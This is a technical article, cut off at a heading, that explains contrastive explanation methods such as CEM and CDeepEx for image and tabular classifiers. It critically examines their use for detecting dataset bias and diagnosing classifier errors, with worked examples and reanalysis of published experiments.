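# Using contrastive explanations to detect dataset bias, diagnose classifier errors and distil learned concepts

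## What contrastive explanations are and how they are computed

A contrastive explanation is an account of why a classifier chose one class rather than another, in terms of features that the input has and features that it lacks. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as images, sentences or rows of a table, into a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers learn their rule from labelled examples, and in a neural network the rule depends on so many numbers that nobody can read it. A contrastive explanation covers a single decision rather than the whole rule. It identifies features of the input that were enough to produce the answer, and missing features that would have changed the answer if they had been present.

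The philosopher Peter Lipton points out in *Making a Difference* that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and that the right answer depends on the "that". A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but explaining why India had one when other countries with the same drought did not requires a different cause, such as India's failure to stock food. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, applies this point to AI, using the example of a program that labels pictures of arthropods. Mentioning the six legs is enough to explain why the program labelled something a beetle rather than a spider, but explaining the label "beetle" without an alternative would require listing every cause. People often leave the alternative unstated, so the explainer has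 to guess it.

When someone asks why a classifier did not predict a particular class, that class is the alternative, or contrast class.

### Flu or pneumonia

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM), which computes contrastive explanations for neural networks. Its vocabulary comes from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum (coughed-up mucus) or chills, most likely has flu rather than pneumonia. The symptoms present fit both diseases, but the absence of sputum and chills makes flu more likely.

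A pertinent positive (PP) is a minimal part of the input that is enough to keep the predicted class when everything else is blanked out. A pertinent negative (PN) is a minimal addition to the input that would change the predicted class, so it must be absent for the prediction to hold. Counterfactual is a broader term for any changed version of the input that the classifier puts in another class, whether the change adds, removes or alters features.

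An invented classifier with four symptoms makes the definitions exact. Each symptom counts as 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not, and the classifier computes

$$s = 0.5 + 2\cdot\text{sputum} + \text{chills} - \text{cough} - \text{fever}$$

It answers "flu" if $s$ is below 0 and "pneumonia" otherwise. Take a patient with cough and fever only.

| Symptoms given to the classifier | $s$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|
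| cough, fever (the patient) | −1.5 | flu |
| cough | −0.5 | flu |
| fever | −0.5 | flu |
| none | +0.5 | pneumonia |
| cough, fever, chills | −0.5 | flu |
| cough, fever, sputum | +0.5 | pneumonia |
| cough, sputum | +1.5 | pneumonia |

Cough or fever alone is enough to keep the answer at flu, but with no symptoms the answer changes. The patient therefore has two PPs of the same size, and a program that prints "flu, because of the cough" reports just one of them, perhaps only because of the order of the columns. Adding chills does not change the answer, but adding sputum does, which makes sputum the only single-feature PN.

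In the last row, cough is "enough by itself" for flu as long as every other symptom stays blank. If sputum is present, even cough and fever together are not enough. To guarantee flu whatever the remaining symptoms are, a set must also specify which symptoms are absent. For example, "cough, no sputum, no chills" yields flu with or without fever. A separate family of formal methods computes sets of this kind.

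A second patient, with sputum and cough, scores +1.5, and the classifier answers pneumonia. Adding fever only lowers the score to +0.5, and adding chills raises it, so no addition changes the answer and this patient has no PN. The PP is empty, because the classifier already answers pneumonia for a blank patient. The explanation therefore omits the sputum, although the decision depends on it. A counterfactual reveals this dependence because it can remove symptoms. Without the sputum, the score is −0.5 and the answer is flu.

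### The two optimisation problems

For four symptoms one can try every combination. For an image of several hundred pixels one cannot, so CEM treats the search as a minimisation. Write $x_0$ for the input, $t_0$ for the class that the classifier gave it, $\delta$ for a change, and $\text{Pred}(x)$ for the classifier's scores on $x$, one per class. A PN is the $\delta$ that minimises

$$c\cdot f^{\text{neg}}_\kappa(x_0,\delta)+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|x_0+\delta-\text{AE}(x_0+\delta)\|_2^2$$

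where $\delta$ may only add to $x_0$, and

$$f^{\text{neg}}_\kappa(x_0,\delta)=\max\{[\text{Pred}(x_0+\delta)]_{t_0}-\max_{i\neq t_0}[\text{Pred}(x_0+\delta)]_i,\;-\kappa\}$$

The class-change loss $f$ subtracts the highest score among the other classes from the original class's score. It is positive while the classifier still predicts the original class and negative once another class scores higher. The margin $\kappa$ sets how large the new class's lead should be. Increasing the lead beyond $\kappa$ does not reduce the loss further.

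The middle terms keep the change small. The term $\|\delta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes, and penalising it makes many of the changes exactly zero, so the explanation is sparse. The term $\|\delta\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared changes, and penalising it discourages large individual changes. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the $\|\delta\|_1$ penalty.

The last term encourages the changed image, $x_0+\delta$, to be realistic. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the training images. It reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, so a large gap between $x_0+\delta$ and its reconstruction suggests that the changed image is unlike anything in the training data. The term's weight, $\gamma$, is zero when no good autoencoder is available.

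For a PP the four terms stay and $\delta$ changes its meaning. It is now the part of the input that remains, and the classifier sees that part alone:

$$c\cdot f^{\text{pos}}_\kappa(x_0,\delta)+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|\delta-\text{AE}(\delta)\|_2^2$$

$$f^{\text{pos}}_\kappa(x_0,\delta)=\max\{\max_{i\neq t_0}[\text{Pred}(\delta)]_i-[\text{Pred}(\delta)]_{t_0},\;-\kappa\}$$

Here the loss is low when the original class beats every rival on the remaining part.

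Dhurandhar and colleagues solved both problems with FISTA, a standard algorithm for objectives with an absolute-value penalty. Each step moves $\delta$ against the gradient of the smooth terms, shrinks every component towards zero by $\beta$ (components within $\beta$ of zero become exactly zero), and then clips the result to the allowed range. The search runs for nine rounds of 1,000 steps, with the weight $c$ starting at 0.1 and changing between rounds. If a round never reaches zero loss, $c$ grows tenfold. If it does, the next round can lower $c$ to increase the relative weight of the penalties, according to Seldon's *CEM*, the manual page for a version of the method in the open-source library Alibi. Across all steps, CEM keeps the $\delta$ with zero loss and the smallest value of $\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2$.

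The flu classifier shows how this objective behaves without the autoencoder and with $\kappa$ at 0. The search uses continuous values, so it can consider half a symptom. For the first patient, a PN has to raise the score by 1.5. Sputum alone does that at a value of 0.75, for a penalty of about 0.64 when $\beta$ is 0.1, the value that Dhurandhar and colleagues used. A blend of 0.61 sputum and 0.28 chills does it for about 0.54. The method would therefore name both symptoms, although one suffices, and $\beta$ would have to rise to 1.5 before the chills dropped out. The problem is worse for the PP. The one with the lowest penalty is a little over a quarter of a cough plus the same of a fever, and no value of $\beta$ would reduce it to one symptom, because $\beta$ weights the sum of the two values, which is the same however one splits it. The penalties thus help determine which features a reader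 sees. Seldon recommends testing how robust the paper's default weights are in each new application.

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, encountered the same shrinking and split the computation into two phases. The first finds which features can be set to zero, and the second moves the remaining features as close as possible to their original values, which turns half a cough into a whole one in the example. For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features as in the flu example, they also give an exact solution that needs no search. It ranks the features by how much each contributes to the predicted class and takes them from the top until the sum passes the threshold. Cough and fever each contribute 1 towards flu and the constant subtracts 0.5, so either one is enough. They show that the size of the smallest PP is always unique, though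 more than one set of features can have that size.

Artelt and Hammer tested their method with logistic regression, a common linear classifier, on four standard data tables. It switched off all but one feature every time, even on the breast cancer data, which has 30. The PP and PN also overlapped in exactly one feature on all four tables, so the single feature that "was enough" was also one that the PN changed. This overlap covers the whole PP, although Artelt and Hammer read it as small, which it is as a count. They themselves say that the two halves tell a user little when they share most of their features.

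### Adding, removing and what counts as blank

CEM explains a classification with a sentence of the form "the input belongs to class $y$ because these features are present and because those are absent", so its PPs may only remove features and its PNs may only add them. If a PP could contain something that the input lacks, the first half of the sentence would be false, and if a PN could delete features, the second half would mix missing features with present ones. In one example from Dhurandhar and colleagues, a handwritten digit is classified as a 3. The PP looks like a thinner 3, and the PN is a short horizontal stroke at the top that would make the digit a 5. Methods that score how much each feature contributed do not highlight that stroke. Similarly, in the flu example, they give one point each to cough and fever but none to sputum, whose value is zero.

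The rule depends on knowing which pixel value represents absence. In the digit images, the background is black, which has the value zero, so any brighter pixel counts as ink. For colour photographs, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as blank. This is much less convincing, because in a photograph of a beach that value may belong to the sea.

Choosing a value that means "no information" is even harder for tables, where a bank balance of zero is itself informative. In a follow-up paper, *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) call zero an unrealistic choice and replace it with a "base value" for each column, ideally one that the user supplies. Otherwise, they use the median of a numerical column and the most frequent entry of a categorical one, because they consider the usual value the least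 interesting. A PP is then the sparsest example of the same class whose values are all no further from the base values than the input's are. A PN is the closest example of another class whose values are all at least as far from the base values as the input's are. In their example, a bank's model rejects a loan application. The PP shows that the model would still have rejected it if the applicant had not needed a co-applicant and had less credit card debt. The PN shows that the model would have accepted it if the applicant had more money in the checking account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants.

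Under this definition, if the median income is 40,000 and an applicant earns 30,000, a PN has to stay at least 10,000 away from the median. It can propose 30,000 or less, or 50,000 or more, but not 35,000, even if 35,000 would be enough to change the decision of the bank's model. Seldon's Alibi library can also fill in the medians or means automatically. According to its manual, this is naive, and finding the uninformative values is often not trivial and requires domain knowledge.

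The problem also arises with images. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up that a classifier may assign a blank image to some class with high confidence. Every PP search for that class then starts from an input the classifier already assigns to it, as happened with the pneumonia patient. Artelt and Hammer propose giving only the PN in such cases, or forcing some features to stay, and they left the blank input's class out of their tests.

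### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Every PN is a counterfactual, since adding it to the input produces a changed input in another class. Artelt and Hammer go further and treat the two as one problem. They define a PN as the smallest change, by the sum of absolute changes, for which the classifier gives a different class $y'$:

$$\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad h(x_0+\delta)=y'\neq t_0$$

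Here $h$ is the classifier. With $x'=x_0+\delta$, this is the standard definition of the nearest counterfactual, so any fast method for computing counterfactuals also computes PNs. The equivalence requires dropping the add-only rule, as their formula does. "Take away the sputum" is therefore a PN for the patient with sputum and cough under their definition, whereas that patient has no PN under CEM's. Their version also lets the user name the contrast class. CEM's loss uses the highest-scoring of all the other classes, so it explains why the input was assigned this class rather than whichever class is nearest. Someone who wants to know why a 3 is not an 8 may get an explanation of why it is not a 5.

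Sources use the terms PN and PP loosely, so readers have to check which definition each source follows. For example, the Alan Turing Institute's catalogue entry *Contrastive Explanation Method* describes PNs as features whose removal would change the prediction, which is the reverse of CEM's meaning. Its example of a PP is £5,000 of extra income that would get a loan approved. Under Dhurandhar and colleagues' definitions, both are parts of a counterfactual, and neither is a PP.

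The other close relative is the adversarial example, an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. CEM is adapted from the attack methods that produce these examples, which, unlike CEM, add and delete freely. This connection is a concern for anyone who wants to learn from a PN. If a few faint grey pixels turn a 3 into a 5, they satisfy the class-change loss, but the user learns only that the network is fragile, not what the network considers a 5.

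Researchers disagree about how counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that the two are formally the same, since both look for the nearest input that gets a different class. In their view, the difference is whether the features mean anything to people, as income does and the brightness of pixel 412 does not. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A classifier that is always right has no adversarial examples, but one can still compute a counterfactual for a picture of a 3, namely a similar picture that shows a 9 and is classified as a 9. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial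 Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derived upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can lie.

I find Freiesleben's distinction the better definition, but it gives little comfort in practice.

Real images are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel patterns, so the nearest point with a different class is usually unlike anything the classifier has seen. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, wrote that standard gradient methods for image counterfactuals still tend to produce adversarial examples. They instead search in a latent space, the space of short lists of numbers from which a generator produces realistic images, so that a small step makes a small, realistic change to the image.

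*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) similarly criticises CEM because its explanations can be mathematically valid without matching any realistic case. It instead shows the nearest training example with a different label. This example is real, but the definition doesn't require the classifier to agree with its label, so it may reveal more about the data than about the classifier.

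Making an explanation more realistic can also make it misleading. When Dhurandhar and colleagues used the autoencoder for their digits, the PP of a 2 grew from a small piece of the tail to a thicker tail and much of the curve. The classifier and its confidence had not changed. The extra pixels came from the autoencoder's model of plausible digits, so they are not evidence about the classifier. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Counterfactual Training* that one can produce plausible counterfactuals for a model that is also highly vulnerable to implausible ones. They instead change the model, training it on its own counterfactuals as it learns, and report that the counterfactuals became up to 90% less implausible and the models harder to attack. This helps people building a classifier, but not an investigator diagnosing one that already exists.

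### Why a perfect score proves little

Dhurandhar and colleagues checked their explanations by feeding them back to the classifiers. On all three of their data sets, every pertinent positive (PP) kept the original class and every pertinent negative (PN) changed it. They concluded that the method reliably produces highly informative explanations.

The conclusion does not follow, because the selection rule guarantees the 100% score. CEM keeps only candidates whose class-change loss has reached zero, which means that the classifier has already confirmed the class. In Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cem*, the program stores a candidate only if the class condition holds. If no candidate meets it, the program logs that it found no PN or PP and returns no explanation. Testing the stored candidates on the same classifier therefore repeats a check that they have passed. The 100% score can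 show only that the search found a candidate for every input tested, which is useful to know about an optimiser.

An adversarial speckle would pass the same test, and so would the pneumonia patient's empty pertinent positive. Testing whether an explanation is informative takes a different experiment, one that measures what a person can do with it. Dhurandhar and colleagues did ask experts to judge some of their explanations.

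### Three uses

Near the end of the 2018 paper, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that CEM could be used for "model debugging", meaning finding biases in a model from the type of errors it makes, and perhaps for improving the model. They did not test either use. The idea has three versions, each of which requires something different from the explanation.

One use is to detect dataset bias, a regularity in the training data that does not hold where people will use the classifier. Suppose that nearly all the pneumonia records in a training set came from one hospital. The hospital's name is then a spurious feature, because it correlates with the label in the data but has no proper bearing on it. If "hospital A" appears as a PN for a flu patient, that is a reason to check for bias. Its absence from the PNs is weaker evidence that the classifier ignores it. Chills, for example, change the flu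 classifier's score by a full point but are not a PN for the patient with cough and fever. A spurious feature of the same weight would not be a PN for that patient either, and would appear only for a patient nearer the boundary, such as one with only a cough.

Another is to diagnose class confusion, a repeated error in which a classifier gives inputs of one class the label of another. Here the investigator knows the contrast class in advance, and it may not be the "nearest rival" that CEM uses. Features from a single explanation may be peculiar to that image, so they have to recur across many confused inputs before they count as evidence about the repeated error.

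The last is to distil what a network has learned into a transparent model, meaning one whose whole decision procedure a person can read, such as a short decision tree. PPs and PNs could serve as the tree's conditions ("cough present, sputum absent"), but its branches would depend on which PP was used when several are equally good. The patient with cough and fever, for example, has two.

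## A digit classifier with a planted bias and a hair-colour classifier that used the eyes

CEM's search determines the contrast class, whereas *CDeepEx* (Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, 2020) lets the user choose it. The method, whose name is short for "contrastive deep explanation", considers only changes that a generator can produce. Feghahati and colleagues tried it on several networks, including one in which they had planted a fault and one in which they say the method discovered a fault.

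### The nearest tie

To explain why a network labels a handwritten digit a 4 rather than a 9, CDeepEx looks for the smallest change to the image, measured in latent space, for which the network gives 4 and 9 equal scores.

It first finds the list of numbers $z_0$ whose generated image $G(z_0)$ comes closest to the input $I$. One common kind of generator, the variational autoencoder (VAE), includes an encoder that computes $z_0$ directly. Another, the generative adversarial network (GAN), has no encoder, so gradient descent has to find $z_0$, with an extra penalty if the network labels the generated image differently from the input. Neither kind reproduces the input perfectly. The method therefore keeps the leftover, $I-G(z_0)$, and adds it to every image that it tries:

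$$I_z=G(z)+\big(I-G(z_0)\big)$$

At $z=z_0$ this is exactly the input. Now write $A$ for the predicted class, $B$ for the contrast class and $\ell_y(z)$ for the logarithm of the probability that the network gives class $y$ on $I_z$. CDeepEx solves

$$z_e=\arg\min_z\|z-z_0\|_2^2$$

subject to

$$\ell_A(z)=\ell_B(z),\qquad \ell_A(z)\ge\ell_{y'}(z)+\varepsilon,\qquad \ell_B(z)\ge\ell_{y'}(z)+\varepsilon$$

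for every other class $y'$. The equation puts the image on the border between 4 and 9, and the inequalities keep every other digit less likely than both, by a margin $\varepsilon$. (Anyone implementing this should watch the signs. The paper prints the leftover as $G(z_0)-I$, which would not restore the input, and Feghahati (2020), in *Deep Contrastive Explanation*, a doctoral dissertation on the same experiments, prints the inequalities the wrong way round.)

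The explanation shows the difference between the input and the tied image, with red for ink to add and blue for ink to remove. For the 4, the red ink closes the gap at the top. The result resembles a pertinent negative, except that ink can be removed as well as added. The tied image is not quite a counterfactual, because the two classes are still tied, but a tiny further step would make it one.

Feghahati and colleagues turn the conditions into penalties and repeatedly run gradient descent, increasing the weight of the penalties by 1% whenever the violation has not shrunk enough. They acknowledge that this will not generally find the best solution overall. The "nearest" point is therefore the nearest one that the local search reached.

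### How a third class gets into the explanation

Without the inequalities, the answer can be about the wrong class. Suppose the network gives an image 20% for 4, 20% for 9 and 60% for 8. The image satisfies the equation, since 4 and 9 are tied, but the network would classify it as an 8. A picture of the change would show how to turn the 4 into an 8.

Feghahati and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a small network that labels 99% of the test images correctly. For each image, they asked why the network had not chosen its second most likely class. Without the inequalities, the search reached a tie between the two classes, but on average a third class was more likely than either, and the resulting pictures often had a third digit superimposed on them. With the inequalities, the original two classes remained the most likely.

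They call the version without inequalities xGEMs, after an earlier method, but the label is unfair to that method. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, minimise a different quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(x^*,G(z)\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(f(G(z)),y_{\text{tar}}\big)$$

The first term measures how far the generated image is from the original $x^*$, and the second measures how far the classifier $f$ is from giving the target label $y_{\text{tar}}$. The search continues until the label switches to the target. It can pass through a third class but is not supposed to stop there. The comparison in *CDeepEx* used the team's own implementation of xGEMs, which differs from CDeepEx mainly in lacking the inequalities. The comparison is good evidence that a search for a tie needs the inequalities, but weak evidence about the original xGEMs.

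When Joshi and colleagues search from a 5 to a 7, their digit classifier's label changes to 8 before it changes to 7, even though the images in between already look like 7s to a person. They conclude that the classifier is biased towards 8 in that region. The intermediate 8 spoils an answer to "why 5 and not 7?", but it is useful to someone listing the classifier's confusions.

### A grey square and the word "very"

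To test whether CDeepEx can expose dataset bias, Feghahati and colleagues trained another digit network on data in which every 8 had a 6×6 grey square in the top left corner and the other digits were unchanged. The network then recognised only 5% of ordinary 8s. When they added the square to every test image, it classified 77% of the other digits as 8s. The network therefore relied largely, but not completely, on the square instead of the digit's shape to identify an 8.

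They then asked "why not 8?" about digits without the square. The picture from CDeepEx showed a square to add in the upper left corner. They also tried three other methods on the same question. Lime switches patches of the image off and fits a simple model to the network's predictions. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer to highlight the regions that most affect a class score. Prediction difference analysis alters small parts of the image and records how the prediction changes. According to Feghahati and colleagues, none of the three maps revealed the bias.

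Feghahati and colleagues judged this by eye, without a score, and the question put the other methods at a disadvantage because they rate the parts of an image for a single class. To get a contrast out of Lime and Grad-CAM, Feghahati and colleagues computed a map for each of the two classes, subtracted one from the other with 400 different weights, and averaged the results that moved the network's probabilities in the right direction. Even then, the corner of the image was empty, so the methods had nothing there to rate. A fairer test would have been to use these methods to explain why an 8 with its square was classified as an 8, but the paper does not report one.

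The dissertation repeats the idea with text. Feghahati took short Yelp reviews, labelled positive or negative, and inserted "very" before the adjectives in the positive ones. A classifier trained on them labelled 85% of test sentences containing "very" as positive. Feghahati then inserted the word into negative reviews and generated explanations for the ones the classifier now got wrong. In all five published examples, the explanation replaces only "very". For example, "it was very gross" becomes "it was pretty gross". For a classifier trained without the planted word, the same method turned "great service excellent work" into "work done shoddy work freshness". The text version apparently works much better when the classifier's decision depends mostly on one word.

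Feghahati also ran a study with people who, unlike the viewers in all these tests, did not already know the answer. The participants, 15 to a group, learned to tell apart two similar digits from Kannada, an Indian script, which were given made-up names. After each answer, one group was told only whether it was right, another also saw a Grad-CAM map, and the third also saw an animation from CDeepEx. Over 20 questions the groups averaged 9.71, 10.33 and 10.67 correct answers, respectively. Feghahati considers the improvement from CDeepEx over no explanation significant (p = 0.0586, with a threshold of 0.1) and the comparison with Grad-CAM inconclusive (p = 0.2952).

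However, guessing between two symbols gives 10 correct answers out of 20 on average. The group without explanations did slightly worse than that, and the CDeepEx group did not do clearly better. The study therefore gives little reason to think that any participants learned the symbols, with or without CDeepEx.

### What the generator contributes

CDeepEx could show the square only because its generator could produce one. Subtracting the input from the tied image cancels the leftover, so the explanation is always $G(z_e)-G(z_0)$, a difference between two generated images. A generator trained only on ordinary digits would be unlikely to produce a grey square. If the input contained one, it would end up in the leftover, which the search cannot change, and the explanation would not show it. Feghahati and colleagues do not say which images they trained the generator on for this test.

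This complicates something they present as an advantage: one can train the generator on entirely different data from the classifier's and share it between classifiers as a standard testing tool. But a dataset bias, such as a scanner's mark or a photographer's watermark, is often specific to one dataset, and a shared generator's training data may not include it. For detecting bias, a generator trained on the classifier's own data seems safer.

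They also tested for the opposite problem, that the explanation might come entirely from the generator. They trained a digit network without any 8s, so it recognised 0% of them, then gradually added 8s and saved copies when it recognised 30%, 60% and 99%. For all four versions, they generated explanations for "why not 8?", using the same generator and three starting points for the search. Feghahati calls the explanations at 0% "bizarre". From one starting point the change removed the gap in the digit's upper curve, and from the other two it closed that gap, but none of the three closed the lower curve, which an 8 needs. At 99% the explanations were consistent and close to what a person would draw. The improvement was not smooth, and the dissertation gives the 30% and 60% networks as an example.

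The four networks received different explanations, so the generator alone did not produce them. The generator may still shape every explanation, because all four cases used the same one and the test could only reveal differences between them. The disagreement between starting points at 0% also shows that some of the variation comes from the search.

Measuring how much the generator contributes to the explanations requires the reverse experiment, with one classifier and several generators. Feghahati and colleagues did this informally. On MNIST, they considered the pictures from a GAN and a VAE visually consistent for most inputs. For a face classifier, they replaced the generator with one trained on a different collection of faces, in which every picture sits inside an oval. The new explanations again agreed with the earlier ones but contained a faint oval. The oval cannot have come from the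 classifier's training data, so it must come from the generator. It is easy to discount because its source is known. A generator's tendency to lighten the eyes along with the hair, for example, would be harder to recognise.

Researchers still regard this as an open problem. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that it can be hard to tell whether a generated image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's model of plausible images, or an artefact of the optimisation.

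### Hair colour and the eyes

The best-known result in *CDeepEx* concerns a fault that nobody had planted. Feghahati and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard image network, to distinguish blond women, dark-haired women and dark-haired men. The training set was part of CelebA, a large collection of face photographs labelled with 40 attributes, and had too few blond men for a fourth class. The network reached 95% accuracy.

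That figure does not show how well the classifier did on blond men, who had no class of their own. According to *SpurLens* (2025), ordinary classifiers trained for hair colour on CelebA often classify fewer than half of them correctly. The labels are also unreliable, and in many disputed cases people cannot determine the hair colour either. Feghahati suspected that such weak labels might lead a network to learn features that only occur alongside the labelled one.

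The team asked why the network had chosen one hair colour over the other for a person of the same sex. There was no class for blond men, so they compared blond and dark-haired women. In the pictures from CDeepEx, the changes were concentrated on the eyes. Without the inequalities, the changes covered most of the face and made it more masculine, because the search had drifted towards the class of dark-haired men. Feghahati and colleagues concluded that the network had learned eye colour instead of hair colour.

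To check, they edited a dark-haired woman's eyes by hand, gradually raising the brightness to the maximum, following CDeepEx's explanation, then lowering it to the minimum, following the explanation from the version without inequalities. They write that lightening the eyes changes the reported hair colour to blond, but their plots show that the network was at least 91% confident that the woman had dark hair at every level of editing. The axis for "dark-haired woman" runs only from about 0.91 to 0.94, and the axis for "blond woman" from about 0.04 to 0.08.

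One can work out how far this is from a tie. In the most favourable reading, the odds of dark hair over blond fell from 0.94/0.04, or 23.5 to 1, to 0.91/0.08, or about 11 to 1. A tie is 1 to 1. On the logarithmic scale that CDeepEx uses to define a tie, the edit covered at most

$$\frac{\ln 23.5-\ln 11.4}{\ln 23.5}\approx 0.23$$

of the distance. The true share is probably smaller, because the same axes also have to fit the curve for darkened eyes. CDeepEx's own image for such a face has to cover the whole distance. At least three quarters of the effect must therefore come from something else in that image, or from the eyes in combination with something else.

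The edit supports the claim that lighter eyes push this network slightly towards "blond", but not that the network uses eye colour instead of hair colour. Testing that would require recolouring the hair and leaving the eyes alone, and Feghahati and colleagues report no such edit. The dissertation is more careful in one place, where it lists "eyes, eyebrows and side hairs" as what the network had learned, which includes some of the hair. By comparison, adding the grey square alone made the digit classifier label 77% of other digits as 8s.

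A search for the smallest change might favour the eyes even if the network relied mainly on hair, because hair fills a large part of a portrait and recolouring it may require a longer step in latent space than altering two small patches. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) tested for this kind of preference using simple images of a square on a background. The brightness of the square was the proper feature, but the brightness of the background was correlated with it, and the network learned to use the background. The paper scored each method on how often its counterfactuals changed the dominant feature, relative to how often that feature really was dominant. Three existing methods, ACE, DiME and FastDiME, scored 37%, 0% and 7%. They rarely flipped the network's prediction, and when they did, they mostly changed the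 smaller feature, the square. The paper did not test CDeepEx, so its results cast doubt on the eye finding but do not refute it.

A generated face can also mislead because attributes are correlated in the data. In *FlowCF* (2026), a method called TABCF had to flip the output of a "male" classifier, and it turned blond hair black. Blond hair is rare among the men in that dataset, but it was not the feature the classifier depended on.

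Two years before *CDeepEx*, Joshi and colleagues studied a hair-colour classifier. Their design avoids some of these difficulties because it counts changes over many faces and compares two networks. They trained one network to distinguish black from blond hair using all the available faces, and the other using only black-haired men and blond women, so that sex predicted hair colour perfectly. For each face, they generated an example with the other hair colour and used a separate network to check whether the person's sex had changed too.

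| Original face | Sex changed, all faces in training | Sex changed, biased training |
|---|---|---|
| Black-haired men | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Black-haired women | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Blond men | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Blond women | 4.8% | 50.2% |
| All | 17.0% | 43.2% |

The overall difference is large, but the pattern across the four groups is better evidence. If the second network used sex as a shortcut, black-haired men should turn into women when their images are changed to "blond", and blond women should turn into men when theirs are changed to "black". The values rose in those two rows and hardly changed in the rows for black-haired women and blond men, who already have the sex that goes with the new label.

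The first column is harder to interpret because almost half of the black-haired men changed sex even with the network trained on all faces. That network may have used sex as well, or the generator may have been trained on so few blond men that the nearest blond face it could produce was a woman's. Distinguishing between these explanations requires comparing the two networks' scores, which works only because both used the same generator.

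Accuracy gave a warning here too. On the same validation images, the biased network scored 91.6% and the other 99.3%.

### Two clothing classifiers with the same accuracy

Explanations are more useful when accuracy doesn't reveal a problem. Feghahati and colleagues trained two networks, VGG16 and the much deeper ResNet101, to 92% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They then generated explanations from each network for why a T-shirt was not a shirt. Shirts in this dataset usually have long sleeves.

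For VGG16, the change removed the T-shirt's short sleeves and made it look like a long-sleeved shirt. For ResNet101, very subtle changes to the T-shirt's surface were enough. To explain why a pair of trousers was not a coat, the method had to add two sleeves before VGG16 scored the two classes equally, but only one for ResNet101. Feghahati and colleagues concluded that VGG16 had learned more general concepts.

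The pictures show that the two networks' boundaries lie in different places near these garments, which the accuracy figure does not reveal. A few garments are not enough to support the conclusion about general concepts. If that conclusion were correct, ResNet101 would, for example, do worse on T-shirts in unfamiliar fabrics, but the team did not test this.

The subtle changes to the surface could also be adversarial. Bender and colleagues warn that a search can find adversarial examples even among realistic images, because a network's output has small irregularities there too. They propose training a second network to imitate the first, from different starting weights, and checking whether the counterfactual also crosses the copy's decision boundary. If it does not, it probably exploited a quirk of the original's weights. For a CelebA classifier of blond hair, 80% of the successful counterfactuals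 from ACE passed this check, as did 64% of those from DiME and 52% of those from FastDiME. Their own method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), uses a smoothed copy of the classifier in its search, and 98% of its counterfactuals passed. The ResNet101 T-shirt example needs a similar check before anyone can conclude that the network relies on fabric.

### Finding a fault and clearing a model

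Feghahati and colleagues make clear that a sensible explanation does not prove that a network uses only proper features. The method produces one example of how the input might change. If that change does not match a person's understanding of the task, it reveals a problem with the classifier. Even if it does match, other changes may alter the output for bad reasons, and one example leaves nearly all possible changes unexamined.

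Bender and colleagues found more than one counterfactual that changed the decision of their blond-hair classifier. One changed the colour of the hair, as hoped, but another altered the masculine or feminine features of the face. An investigator who had stopped after the first would have missed that the classifier also used sex.

SCE found the second route because, after each counterfactual, it blocks the direction it has just taken and searches again. Repeating an ordinary search from a new random start does not work nearly as well. Bender and colleagues planted a small copyright tag in CelebA so that it correlated with smiling, trained a network on the altered images, and generated two counterfactuals per image with each method. They scored how much the two differed, where 0 means that both changed the face's attributes in the same direction. ACE, DiME and FastDiME scored between 0 and 1.8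 out of 100, and SCE scored 30.9. Agreement between repeated runs, such as CDeepEx's runs from three starting points, therefore shows that the search is stable, but not that the network has no other route to the same label.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study a mathematical version of the problem in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They ask how much an explanation narrows down what the classifier could be. They start with all the functions the classifier might be, given what one already knows, and keep those that fit both the prediction and the explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning less able to fit random labels. If one knows only that the classifier is differentiable, a counterfactual is not informative, because ruling out the functions that disagree at one point leaves others that can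 do almost anything elsewhere. It becomes informative if the classifier is known to be Lipschitz-continuous, which means that its output cannot change faster than a fixed rate.

Günther and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of counterfactual that usually go by the same name. If a counterfactual is the nearest one to the input, every closer point must have the original label, so the explanation describes a whole region. A counterfactual found by local search shows only that one particular point has a different label. CDeepEx searches locally, so its explanations lack the stronger guarantee.

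Their results concern tables rather than images, and a trained network is presumably much better behaved than an arbitrary differentiable function, so the theorem does not make CDeepEx's pictures worthless. But reassurance has to come from something other than the picture. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose how robust or simple the classifier is, or provide explanations that hold throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

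## Invoices, brain scans, faces and skin lesions: explanations judged by people

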